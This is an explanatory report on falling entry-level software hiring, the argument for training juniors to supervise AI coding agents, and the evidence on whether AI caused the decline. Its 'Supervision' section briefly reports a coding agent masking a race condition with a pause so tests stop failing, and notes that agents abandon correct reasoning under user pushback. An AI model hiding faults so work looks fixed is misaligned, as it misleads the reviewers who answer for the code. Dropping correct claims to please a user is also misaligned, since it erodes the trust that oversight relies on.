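# The decline in junior software engineer hiring and the training of engineers to supervise AI coding

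## Junior engineers, AI coding agents and the argument for training

Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs. A junior engineer is someone in roughly the first three years of paid software work, though studies variously define the group by age, years of experience or job grade. A senior engineer has enough experience to design systems and judge other people's code without close guidance. Charity Majors, an engineer who writes about how software teams work, estimated on the Stack Overflow blog (2024) that going from junior to senior takes at least seven years of daily practice.

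Most software engineers used to learn by taking a first job and doing small tasks that more experienced colleagues checked. Fewer people now get that first job. Employment of American developers aged 22 to 25 has dropped nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, according to figures that Seldo (2026) cites in *A proposal*. Meanwhile, AI systems that write code have spread. Anthropic, which sells one of them, reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity from such systems has more than doubled since late 2025.

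Many engineers worry about the decline in junior hiring at a time when AI systems are writing code. Somebody has to check that code, and the people best able to do it are senior engineers, who start out as junior ones.

### What junior engineers did

In *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon observed eight recent graduates at Microsoft for 85 hours over their first six months. According to a list from a talk Begel gave on this research, which appears in Third Bit's *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), the graduates read code, documentation and specifications far more than they wrote them. They also did much more reproducing, reporting and sorting of bugs than debugging. Their troubles came mainly from poor communication, and much less from weak technical skills.

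The tasks then grew on a rough schedule. Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, interviewed 32 developers who had just joined a team at Microsoft and 15 managers who had just received a new developer. In one manager's plan, the newcomer spends the first week fixing simple bugs or changing configuration settings, mostly to learn how the team releases code. They spend the next two or three weeks on small bugs and simple features, then three to nine months on more bugs and features in one part of the system, until they know it well. Only then do they design a new feature. In a follow-up survey answered by only 37 managers, 86% said they onboarded juniors by gradually increasing the difficulty of their tasks, compared with 49% for seniors.

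In the early tasks, somebody else had already decided what the program should do, and the junior worked out how to make it do that. Two Microsoft executives, Russinovich and Hanselman, describe the same arrangement in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*. Technical leads kept the complex work that spanned several parts of a system and gave the simpler pieces to juniors, commonly around ten to a lead.

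Before a junior engineer's change reached the product, a colleague read it. Engineers call this code review, and at many firms it applies to everyone. At Google, at least one other engineer must review every change to the main body of code, according to *Software Engineering at Google* (2017). The reviewer sees the old and new versions side by side and writes comments. The author then revises the change and sends it back, and they repeat this until both are satisfied and no automated check blocks the change. It is then ready to merge into the shared code. Code review takes up thousands of developer-years every year at Google, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024).

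Engineers also learned a good deal from code review. *Code review and cooperative pair programming best practice* (2017) describes a team that made reviews mandatory to find bugs and found that they also spread knowledge among its members. The team required two reviewers instead of one whenever new members joined.

Because of all this attention, a new hire at first takes up more of a team's time than their work saves. Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) explains that newcomers need to know things about the project that only the people already working on it can tell them, so those people stop building to explain. The newcomer's own work later makes up for the lost time, if the newcomer stays. This holds for experienced hires too. Majors estimates that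 a senior needs six to nine months to get up to speed, and that a junior becomes a net gain within six months to a year.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps. It reads files, writes code, runs tests and revises its work when the tests fail. Earlier AI tools mostly completed the line or function that a programmer was already typing.

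This invented example follows the steps in Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* for giving a task to GitHub's agent, Copilot. Customers of an online shop complain that their billing export leaves out anything they bought on the last day of the month. A team member writes up the complaint as an "issue", an entry in the project's list of things to fix, and assigns it to Copilot as they might to a colleague. Copilot reacts to the issue with a pair-of-eyes emoji and creates a branch, a separate version of the code where changes can do no harm. It then opens a draft pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into the main code.

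Then it works in an isolated environment on a remote machine. It finds the date comparison that drops the last day, corrects it, adds a test for that case and runs the tests, saving its changes to the branch and posting status messages as it goes. It then asks the team member for a review. Suppose the team member notices that the fix still fails for customers in another time zone. They leave a comment saying so, and the agent revises the code. The team member then rereads the code, approves it and merges a fix written entirely by the agent.

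Coding agents' fixes often need more work than this. Microsoft's *How the .NET MAUI Team uses GitHub Copilot for Productivity* (2025) describes a run in which the agent's fix passes its tests and is merged straight away as a "dream scenario". Stephen Toub of Microsoft later reported figures for .NET's runtime, which many businesses depend on. Over ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests, and the team merged 535 of them, or 61%.

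Microsoft recommends the agent for fixing bugs, building small features, writing tests and documentation, and tidying existing code. The manager's plan for a newcomer's first nine months lists nearly the same tasks. This overlap led people to ask what junior engineers are for.

Agents can now do far more than junior work. Russinovich and Hanselman report that seven engineers working part-time built a preview of Microsoft's Office Agent in ten weeks, and that AI generated 98% of its roughly 110,000 lines. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), which presents findings from a retreat the software consultancy held in June, mentions a compiler for the old business language COBOL that took three days and about $5,000 in AI usage. Nobody used to ask a new graduate to write a compiler, which has to translate any program written in a language into instructions a machine can run.

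### Supervision

Supervision means deciding what an agent should build, checking what it built, correcting it and answering for the result. This idea draws heavily on Annie Vella's study of 158 professional engineers, which Martin Fowler (2026) summarises in *Fragments*. Vella found that engineers who used AI had moved from creating things towards verifying them, and proposed the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Vella places this work in a "middle loop" between what programmers often call the inner loop of writing and testing code and the outer loop of reviewing and releasing it. The research ended in April 2025, before agents improved greatly, and Fowler thinks the improvement has sped up the shift.

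Thoughtworks gives some examples of what this involves day to day. Engineers divide a large system into pieces that an agent can handle and write down the standards the code has to meet. They read code that looks good and ask whether it will work under heavy load. They also combine parts that several agents made at the same time.

Russinovich and Hanselman describe a case where an agent's work was hard to check. A program kept crashing because of a race condition, a fault in which two parts of a program run at once and the outcome depends on which acts first. The agent inserted a short pause, which can stop the crash from appearing in tests without fixing the fault. A junior engineer might well have accepted the change. An engineer who understood the problem objected, and the agent withdrew its explanation. The withdrawal is weak evidence that the explanation was wrong, because agents also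 abandon correct reasoning when a user pushes back.

The last part of the definition, answering for the result, goes beyond Vella's three activities, but it belongs in the definition because an agent cannot take the blame. *When Code Becomes Abundant* (Kohl and Carro, 2026) names "accountability collapse" as a central risk once engineers stop constructing code themselves. Toub's team at Microsoft insists that it is fully responsible for everything it ships, whoever or whatever wrote it.

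Supervising differs from writing code, as the billing example shows, although the race condition suggests that it may draw on much of the same knowledge. It also differs from managing people. Fowler noted that senior developers at a retreat in early 2026 saw a lot of similarity between managing agents and managing juniors, and the comparison is fair for assigning and checking work. But a manager of people also helps them grow, judges their performance and settles their quarrels. Majors makes the most important point for training, which is that when an engineer edits generated code, the code didn't come from a person who is trying to learn. Some teams save their corrections as written instructions for the agent's next session, which makes the agent better equipped but doesn't train anyone new to check its work.

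### Offshoring and outsourcing

Junior jobs can also disappear from a country because firms move them abroad, which is called offshoring. The work may go to the firm's own staff there or to a contractor. Offshoring is easy to confuse with outsourcing, which means handing work to another company in any country. A New York bank that opens its own engineering office in Hyderabad is offshoring. If it hires a contractor in Ohio, it is outsourcing, and if it hires a contractor in Hyderabad, it is doing both.

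When a junior job moves from New York to Hyderabad, it drops out of the American figures, but somebody is still learning the trade, whereas nobody learns from doing the tasks when an agent takes them over. The person in Hyderabad may become a senior engineer some years later, at the bank if it employs them directly or at a contractor if the job is outsourced.

### The pipeline argument

According to the pipeline argument, firms must hire and train junior engineers now because only they can become the future supervisors of AI coding. People usually make the argument in a sentence or two, which hides its five premises.

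1. Entry-level software hiring has fallen and will not recover by itself.
2. AI-written software needs people who are able to oversee and correct it.
3. That ability comes from years of practice that begin in junior jobs.
4. Firms left to themselves will train too few people.
5. The need will outlast the people who can meet it now.

The conclusion is that firms should hire and train juniors now, or that somebody should give them reasons to.

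Even if most of this argument is right, its conclusion could be wrong for either of two reasons. First, practice in a junior job may be unnecessary. If a good six-month course can teach a graduate to supervise agents, firms can wait until they run short of supervisors and train people then. The loss of junior jobs would still be hard on graduates, but it would not threaten the supply of supervisors. Second, agents may stop needing human correction within ten years. Today's seniors could supervise them until then, and nobody would have to replace those seniors.

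Without premise 4, a shortage might still be coming, but firms that foresaw it would train people out of self-interest, and nobody would need to push them. If the premise holds, each firm can act sensibly while the industry as a whole runs out of senior engineers, so the conclusion is addressed both to firms and to anyone who can change what training costs them.

The case for acting now depends on how long the training takes. If Majors is right that it takes seven years to train a senior engineer, each graduate who went unhired in 2024 means one fewer senior engineer in 2031.

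Russinovich and Hanselman make nearly this argument, and want firms to accept that juniors reduce capacity at first. Majors made it in June 2024, when the tools were still, in her words, like "a really fancy autocomplete", and accused the industry of "cannibalizing our own future". *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) draws on 14 interviews in South Korea and concludes that AI is taking over the tasks through which juniors used to become seniors. *The Ladder is Missing Rungs* (Allan, 2026) describes a "supervision paradox", in which relying on AI tools stunts the skills that people need to oversee them. A post on emptysqua.re treats the end of junior hiring as a tragedy of the commons, in which each firm uses up a shared supply of engineers that none of them replenishes.

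People who reject the argument for training dispute different premises. *The End of the Coder?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2026 that models might be six to 12 months from doing all software engineering tasks end to end. If so, there would be little left to supervise. Ankit Jain, whom Fowler quotes and disagrees with, thinks humans should set the acceptance criteria and leave all code review to layers of automated checks. One of the senior engineers whom Yu and Moon interviewed expects children who grow up building things with AI to be at senior level already when they start work.

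Others want companies to hire juniors but don't share the pessimism. Willison (2026) quotes findings from a Thoughtworks retreat, where participants judged juniors more profitable than ever because AI tools get them through the costly early phase faster. They worried instead about mid-level engineers. A few months later, however, a warning of an "apprenticeship crisis" came out of the consultancy's June retreat. Trindade (2026), in *The Kids Are Alright*, thinks there will always be simpler projects for juniors to lead, with agents doing the coding, and calls experience "the depreciating asset" in an industry that changes so quickly.

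Some employers share the worry but hire seniors anyway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Clark expects serious damage to the wider economy once employers elsewhere do the same. A start-up founder in South Korea told Yu and Moon that his firm had let many of its juniors go in the second half of 2025, with no effect on its output. He could think of nothing a junior did better than Claude. He also said that finding the next generation of seniors was a serious problem and that nobody had a solution.

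## How far entry-level software hiring has fallen

The pipeline argument rests on the premise that entry-level software hiring has fallen and will not recover by itself. Most people who have measured this hiring have found a fall, but their published figures range from 20% to 76%. Much of the variation arises because they count different things.

### Five measures of one market

Job postings are adverts, while hires are the people who start a job in a given period. Employment is everyone who has a job on a given date. Graduate unemployment covers people with a degree who are looking for work in any field and haven't found it. The junior share of hires is the fraction who are juniors, so it also depends on how many seniors a firm hires.

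These can move in opposite directions. Imagine a firm with 100 junior engineers. Each year 20 of them leave or get promoted, and the firm hires 20 new graduates to replace them. This year it decides to hire mostly experienced people.

| | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts for engineers | 50 | 60 | up 20% |
| Engineers hired, all levels | 50 | 55 | up 10% |
| New graduates hired | 20 | 10 | down 50% |
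| New graduates' share of hires | 40% | 18% | down 22 points |
| Junior engineers on staff | 100 | 90 | down 10% |

This would look like a boom in the job adverts but a collapse in new-graduate hires. Unemployment might barely change. If six of the ten graduates who missed out take other jobs, two go back to university and two keep looking, only the last two count as unemployed.

Junior employment also lags behind hiring, so it keeps falling for years after hiring has stopped falling. If the firm keeps hiring ten graduates a year, and a fifth of its juniors still leave or move up each year, its 100 juniors become 90 after one year, 82 after two and about 76 after three, eventually levelling off at 50.

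### Job postings

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American postings for software developers rose almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings of all kinds fell 7%. Indeed measures from February 2025 because Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, that month. The market for software jobs was also near its low point then, which makes the rise look larger.

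In June 2026, software job postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while job postings overall had returned to their February 2020 level. By inference, software postings were around 37% below their pre-pandemic level when the rebound began.

Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software job adverts between May 2025 and May 2026. (Jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, and the two categories overlap.) The other 29% came from roles below senior level, so adverts for those roles must have increased too. It is unclear whether adverts for junior engineers increased, because the 29% combines them with mid-level engineers.

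This leaves the second half of the premise open. Demand for software engineers began rising again without any deliberate effort to raise it. A recovery that begins with senior engineers could spread to juniors if firms run short of experienced people and hire less experienced ones instead, but sixteen months into the recovery there was little sign of that.

### New-graduate hires

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers and companies in a database of some 650 million people, reports the steepest declines. According to its *State of Talent Report* (2026), twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Stripe, now hire roughly 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. Their overall hiring is down 25%, and their hiring of engineers is down only 11%.

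According to CIO Dive, a new graduate here is someone with less than a year of experience. The 65% fall appears to cover all jobs at these companies, not only engineering. Design hiring fell 48% and marketing hiring 36%, so the fall for junior engineers alone could well be smaller than 65%. It would still have to be very large to fit with the rest of the report. SignalFire describes an industry built around a core of senior engineers, and found that 2025 graduates of the top 20 American computer science programmes were 45% less likely than the class of 2022 to get a job at one of the twelve companies.

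The size of the decline depends heavily on the starting year. At the 2022 peak, total hiring at these companies was 63% above its 2019 level, so hiring that is 25% below 2019 is about 54% below the peak. SignalFire's 2019 baseline is more sensible, since few people think firms should have kept hiring at the 2022 rate.

SignalFire reports that new-graduate hiring at early-stage start-ups is down about 76% since 2019, although engineering hiring is up 7% and overall hiring is down only 4%. This is an extreme form of the pattern at the invented firm above. The 76% figure deserves some suspicion, because a year earlier SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) gave a much smaller drop for start-ups. According to a summary in Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs*, new graduates made up just under 6% of start-up hires, down somewhat over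 30% from before the pandemic. If both figures are right, start-ups cut their intake of new graduates by around two-thirds in a year while hiring nearly as many people overall as in 2019. That may have happened, or SignalFire may have changed whom it counts. Outsiders can't check, because its database is proprietary.

The two reports agree more closely on large companies. In the 2025 edition, new graduates made up 7% of hires at the biggest technology firms, less than half their share in 2019. The 2026 figures imply a similar drop. If new-graduate hires are at 35% of their old level and all hires are at 75%, the new-graduate share has fallen to 0.35/0.75, or about 47%, of what it was.

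Articles and talks often repeat that postings for junior developers have fallen by 67%, a figure with no traceable origin. The closest match is SignalFire's 65%, which measures hiring at twelve companies, not job postings across a country. Someone may have turned one figure into the other, though nothing establishes this. The pipeline argument doesn't need the 67% figure and would be better made without it.

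### The ADP payroll study

Payroll records are a firmer guide to employment than job adverts because they show who was actually paid. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms with more than 26 million workers in total. The three Stanford researchers first released the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later. They cite work suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling, which may make adverts even less reliable. Employers have also been asking for more experience, so the number of adverts can hold steady while openings for beginners disappear.

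The researchers kept only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Otherwise, a firm that switched to another payroll company would look as if it had sacked its entire staff. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers divided them into six age groups: 22 to 25, 26 to 30, 31 to 34, 35 to 40, 41 to 49, and 50 and over. Age has to stand in for experience, so a 36-year-old in a first software job counts as mid-career.

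Next they ranked occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does, and divided the ranking into five groups. For the main results, they used GPT-4 ratings from an earlier study of how much language models could help with each task in a job. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants, receptionists, customer service representatives and chief executives.

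Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the three less exposed groups. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. There would have been about 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. The researchers call this gap the kept-pace shortfall.

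0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Employment is 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the comparison group. The actual fall was 11%, and the gap is larger because the comparison group was growing. The 19% figure covers all the exposed occupations, from bookkeeping to law, not just software. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

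The shortfall widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a different calculation that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. Comparing them directly with the 19% figure makes the decline look faster than the researchers found. Some of the widening may also reflect the lag described above, since the number of young workers keeps shrinking for a while when hiring stays low, even if it falls no further.

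The fall is steeper for young software developers. In slides from January, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was 20% lower in September 2025 than in late 2022. A 20% fall would leave their employment about 27% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of the same less exposed workers, although the two figures being compared end nine months apart. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the charts monthly, still described large declines for this age group in July 2026, with modest declines for the next-youngest developers and growth for older ones.

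Some reports give the wrong start date for the 20% decline. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) describes employment of young developers as falling nearly 20% "from 2024", but the researchers measured the decline from late 2022. The later start date makes the decline seem much faster.

The fall in entry-level hiring is barely visible in the job market as a whole. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown by 1.1% a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 3.8% a year. But that age group held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, so even a sharp fall hardly changes the total.

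### Fewer hired or more leaving

Employment can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave, and the two would affect the supply of future senior engineers differently. If firms were pushing juniors out, engineers two or three years into their training would lose the rest of it, whereas current juniors can keep learning if firms have only stopped hiring new ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm who had not been there the month before, and a departure when a worker was no longer there. They divided the twelve-month totals by the number of workers a year earlier. Since 2022, both rates have fallen across age groups, in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among young workers, the departure rate fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones, whereas mass layoffs in exposed jobs would have had the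 opposite effect. Young workers' hiring rates in the two groups of jobs diverged after 2022. The researchers also checked whether young workers were ageing out of the group or moving into less exposed occupations, and found that neither had changed enough to matter.

This is fairly good evidence that young people are having more trouble getting hired than keeping their jobs. However, it covers exposed occupations in general, so it doesn't settle whether the same is true in software. When fewer people quit, fewer jobs open up, so some of the drop in junior hiring may be due to fewer departures. The researchers also mention a Californian study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations.

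### What national surveys show

The ADP sample leans towards large firms, includes hardly any with fewer than ten employees, and leaves out every firm founded since January 2021. If young engineers had moved from big companies to new start-ups, many of their jobs would seem to have disappeared. The pattern looks similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, but this still leaves out small firms that never used ADP.

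The researchers compared their results with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly household survey. In the ADP records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by about 13 percentage points between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was only about 2 points, with a margin of error running from a gap of 5.5 points to a small lead for the exposed occupations. From the survey alone, one could reasonably doubt that anything had happened to young workers nationally.

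Most of the mismatch comes from education, health and public administration. In those sectors, the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while the ADP records show it growing more slowly. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) attribute part of the mismatch to the Census Bureau's recent changes to how it weights the survey. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree: the growth gap between exposed and less exposed occupations is 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. The survey's margin of error is wide even there, from 7 to 35 points, but it excludes zero. Software companies, consultancies and banks all belong to this group, so doubts about the national figures matter less for software.

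Another government survey, the monthly Current Population Survey, is harder to reconcile with the payroll records. Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* used it to examine employment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 in computer occupations. Their employment was flat for much of 2023 and 2024 and may have risen after that. That is weak for an occupation that used to grow quickly, but much better than a 20% fall. Over the five years from 2019, employment of graduates in this age group still grew four times as fast in computing as it did overall.

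Some of the difference comes from the starting date, because a comparison with 2019 includes the hiring boom, while one with late 2022 begins just after its peak. Computer occupations also include support staff and network administrators, not only developers. The survey reaches few young people in computing, so its estimates fluctuate from month to month. The payroll records are more convincing for software developers because they cover many more people, though the 20% figure is most reliable for established, mostly larger firms.

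### Unemployment among computer science graduates

Computer science graduates are more likely to be unemployed than graduates in most other subjects. In the New York Fed's latest table, reproduced by Techstrong.it, the unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 was 7.0% in computer science and 7.8% in computer engineering, compared with 4.2% across all subjects. Computer science had the fifth-highest rate of 73 subjects, according to *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026).

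The New York Fed's table, released in February 2026, uses data from 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. The bank's more recent figures don't separate graduates by subject. In June 2026, 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.1% of all college graduates.

By other measures, computer science graduates look better off than most. Only 19.1% were underemployed, which the New York Fed defines as working in a job that does not typically require a degree, compared with 39.4% of all graduates. Their median early-career wage was $87,000, against $58,000 across all subjects. This may help explain their high unemployment. A computer science graduate who expects a well-paid job may hold out for one and count as unemployed in the meantime, while a philosophy graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

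The rates for single subjects are also very uncertain. The previous edition of the table estimated unemployment among computer engineering graduates at 7.5%, but Economic Innovation Group calculated that the true rate could be between 4% and 11% because the survey had reached so few of them. The rise in computer science from 6.1% in that edition to 7.0% in the latest could easily be noise. Across all computing subjects, where the sample is larger, unemployment rose from just under 4% in 2022 to just under 6% in 2023. Even then, 90% of young computing graduates had a job, a higher proportion than in the decade before the pandemic.

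Graduate unemployment is probably the weakest of the five measures for testing the pipeline argument. Computing graduates hold only about 30% of the jobs in computer occupations, so the rate leaves out most of the people who might become software engineers. It also counts graduates as employed whether they are learning to build software or have found good jobs doing something else, and the second group will not be checking AI agents' code in 2033.

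### Other countries

Britain's job market is weak in general. In February 2026, the United Kingdom had the lowest level of job postings, relative to the start of 2020, of the European countries in Indeed Hiring Lab's *Hiring Lab Chartbook Global Labor Market Workforce Trends* (2026). These postings cover all kinds of jobs, so a British graduate who can't find software work may be suffering from a slump that has little to do with software.

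Demand for software workers seems to be holding up better than demand for other workers in much of the rich world. Software's share of all job postings has risen since January 2025 in most of the large economies that Indeed Hiring Lab analysed, most consistently in English-speaking ones, with Germany and France as exceptions. But the number of software postings can fall even as their share rises. If a country's total postings drop by 10% while software's share grows from 5% to 5.5%, software postings fall by 1%. The share also doesn't separate junior jobs from senior ones.

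The closest foreign match to the ADP results comes from Denmark. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age there, with young workers in exposed occupations falling behind. This makes it less likely that the American pattern is specific to ADP's customers.

According to payroll records, American firms have mostly kept the young workers they had and hired fewer new ones. The South Korean founder in Yu and Moon's study instead let many of his juniors go, but Yu and Moon interviewed too few people to tell whether his firm is typical of South Korea.

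## How much of the fall is due to AI

Why junior hiring fell affects whether it will recover by itself. If firms cut back because borrowing had become expensive, they should hire more juniors as it gets cheaper. If they cut back because AI does much of a junior's work, cheaper borrowing won't bring those jobs back, and better AI may remove more of them.

The possible causes are hard to separate because they occurred at almost the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, when technology companies were near the peak of a hiring boom, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

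### How AI can help juniors and still reduce their number

Seniority-biased technological change is technology that lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior workers in the same occupation. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) adapts the idea from "skill-biased" change, which favours educated workers over less educated ones. In experiments, AI tools tend to help inexperienced workers most, which ought to make juniors better value for employers, yet firms that adopt AI seem to employ fewer of them. The paper aims to reconcile these findings.

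Their explanation is that an experiment gives everybody the same task, whereas juniors and seniors in a firm do different ones. For example, a team with ten juniors might have to produce a fixed amount of software. An agent takes over the simple bug fixes and tests that filled 30% of the juniors' time, which leaves enough work for seven. AI also makes juniors 25% faster at everything else, so 5.6 of them can do the work of seven. With AI's help, they can also build some features that used to need a senior, which adds enough work for one more junior. The team then needs 6.6 juniors instead of ten, though each gets more done than before. It can shrink without sacking anyone by not replacing the juniors who leave or get promoted.

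How much the gain in speed matters depends on how the tasks fit together. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, the junior labour needed for a task that people still do changes by a factor of

ρ(1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

Here δ is the gain in juniors' speed, and σ is how easily the firm can substitute one task for another. The remaining term, ρ, is never above 1 and reflects the firm's shift towards whatever AI has made cheapest. If tasks come in fixed proportions, as when every feature needs a test, σ is 0 and ρ is 1. A 25% gain in speed then multiplies the number of juniors needed by 1/1.25, or 0.8, as in the example. If σ is well above 1, the firm may do so much more of the juniors' kind of work that it wants more juniors.

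The model holds output fixed, but firms may well build more software once it costs less. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that cheaper and better software has in the past raised demand enough to increase the number of developers. The team in the example would have to build about 50% more software to keep all ten juniors busy. Its seniors would benefit from any growth sooner, since the agent took over none of their tasks. The recovery in software job adverts since 2025 has been mostly in senior roles, which fits this pattern.

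Job adverts also give some direct evidence that AI is displacing junior tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched adverts to a standard list of work tasks. After 2023, tasks exposed to AI became less common in adverts for junior jobs at firms that had adopted it, with no similar change in those for senior jobs. They found little sign that firms were handing seniors' tasks to juniors.

### Other explanations

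Higher interest rates make it more expensive to pay people now for work that will earn money later. Junior engineers take a while to earn a firm more than they cost, so a firm that is short of money may well stop hiring them before it cuts anything else.

Overhiring during the pandemic could have had a similar effect, because technology companies with more engineers than they needed would have hired few people until staffing returned to normal. Remote work might also have hurt juniors in particular. Newcomers probably learn less from colleagues they never sit beside, and a firm might respond by hiring people who need less teaching.

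The American labour market has had little hiring and few layoffs since 2022. This hardly affects people with jobs, but it makes it hard for graduates to find work. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. That looks more like a weak market than mass replacement by AI. Still, calling the market "low hire, low fire" doesn't explain why firms became reluctant to hire.

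A change in how American tax law treats software spending, and the movement of jobs abroad, may have played a part too.

### Junior job adverts after ChatGPT

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) used data from Lightcast, a company that collects nearly all American online job adverts. It counted a software developer advert as junior if it asked for three years' experience or less, and as senior if it asked for four or more. Before ChatGPT's release, the numbers of junior and senior adverts had moved roughly together. In the 12 months after the release, junior adverts fell by 14 to 15% relative to senior ones.

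Comparing juniors with seniors removes the effect of anything that hit all software hiring equally. To test whether firms had become less willing to hire juniors in general, Westby and colleagues repeated the comparison for mechanical engineers, who have similar education and pay but do more physical work. Adverts for junior mechanical engineers showed no clear fall relative to senior ones. Junior adverts in other computing occupations also fell, but the fall in software was 11 to 13% deeper. These comparisons make it unlikely that firms became less willing to hire junior engineers of all kinds. They are weaker evidence against overhiring as the cause, because mechanical engineering probably had no pandemic hiring boom comparable to software's.

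Employers also raised the average experience they asked for in software adverts, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later. Westby and colleagues held the mix of job titles constant and found that nearly all of the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same titles. This could mean that AI had taken over the simple work in those jobs. But the researchers also cite earlier work showing that employers raise their requirements when the job market is weak, and software hiring was already slowing in 2022.

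Knowledge of AI did little to protect beginners. Junior adverts that asked for AI skills dropped from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 two years later, a fall of 46%, while senior ones dropped by 9%. (The paper gives the junior fall as 86%, apparently from dividing by the later number.)

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, also used Lightcast's data but found that junior and senior adverts had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The two economists work for Google, which sells AI tools. They looked at all the occupations most exposed to AI, not just software, and used the junior and senior labels that Lightcast infers from job titles and descriptions. If an advert for a "software engineer" used to ask for three years' experience and now asks for four, Westby and colleagues would move it from junior to senior, but Lightcast's label might well stay the same.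 Part of the disagreement may therefore be about whether a junior job still counts as junior once employers require more experience for it.

### Firms that took up AI

If AI is responsible, firms that use it should have changed their hiring more than firms that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this with the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at the adopters moved in parallel with junior employment elsewhere. Junior employment at the adopters then fell by about 9% relative to other firms over six quarters, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. Their senior employment did not depart from its earlier trend.

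Adopters are much larger than other firms on average, so something besides AI could have affected them differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that adopters' junior employment responded unusually strongly to surprises in interest rates. They also compared each firm's juniors with its own seniors, which removes anything that affects the whole firm, and still found a drop of roughly 9%. However, a firm that had already decided to run with fewer juniors might advertise for an AI specialist as part of the same plan, and these comparisons would then overstate AI's effect.

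Even if AI caused the entire 9% drop in junior employment at firms that adopted it, that drop alone would explain little of a national fall. Those firms have about 16% of the jobs in the data, so the drop would lower overall junior employment by only about 1.4%. These figures cover all junior workers, not just software engineers, and leave out the effect of AI at firms where people use it without an official plan.

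*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) comes closer to an experiment in software itself. It studies 5,425 large firms that keep their code on GitHub. These firms review their GitHub contracts on dates set before the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. GitHub could sell Copilot at each review, so some firms got an early offer for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

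A review made a firm 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot a year later. It also lowered the firm's hiring of technical staff by 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, or about 8%. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole effect must have come from the firms that bought it because of the review. Dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption gives the size of the change at those firms:

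−0.087 / 0.193 = −0.45

On the same scale, −0.45 is a fall of 36%. For junior software engineers, the fall was about 45%. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in junior hiring for systems and infrastructure, where people write less code, and no increase in departures.

The 45% estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 85%. It applies only to firms that adopted Copilot because of a contract review, and the people they didn't hire may have found work elsewhere. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although a finding that Copilot reduces hiring is unlikely to help sell it. This is still the best evidence that an AI coding tool has lowered junior hiring, because the timing of a contract review is unlikely to depend on how many graduates a firm wants.

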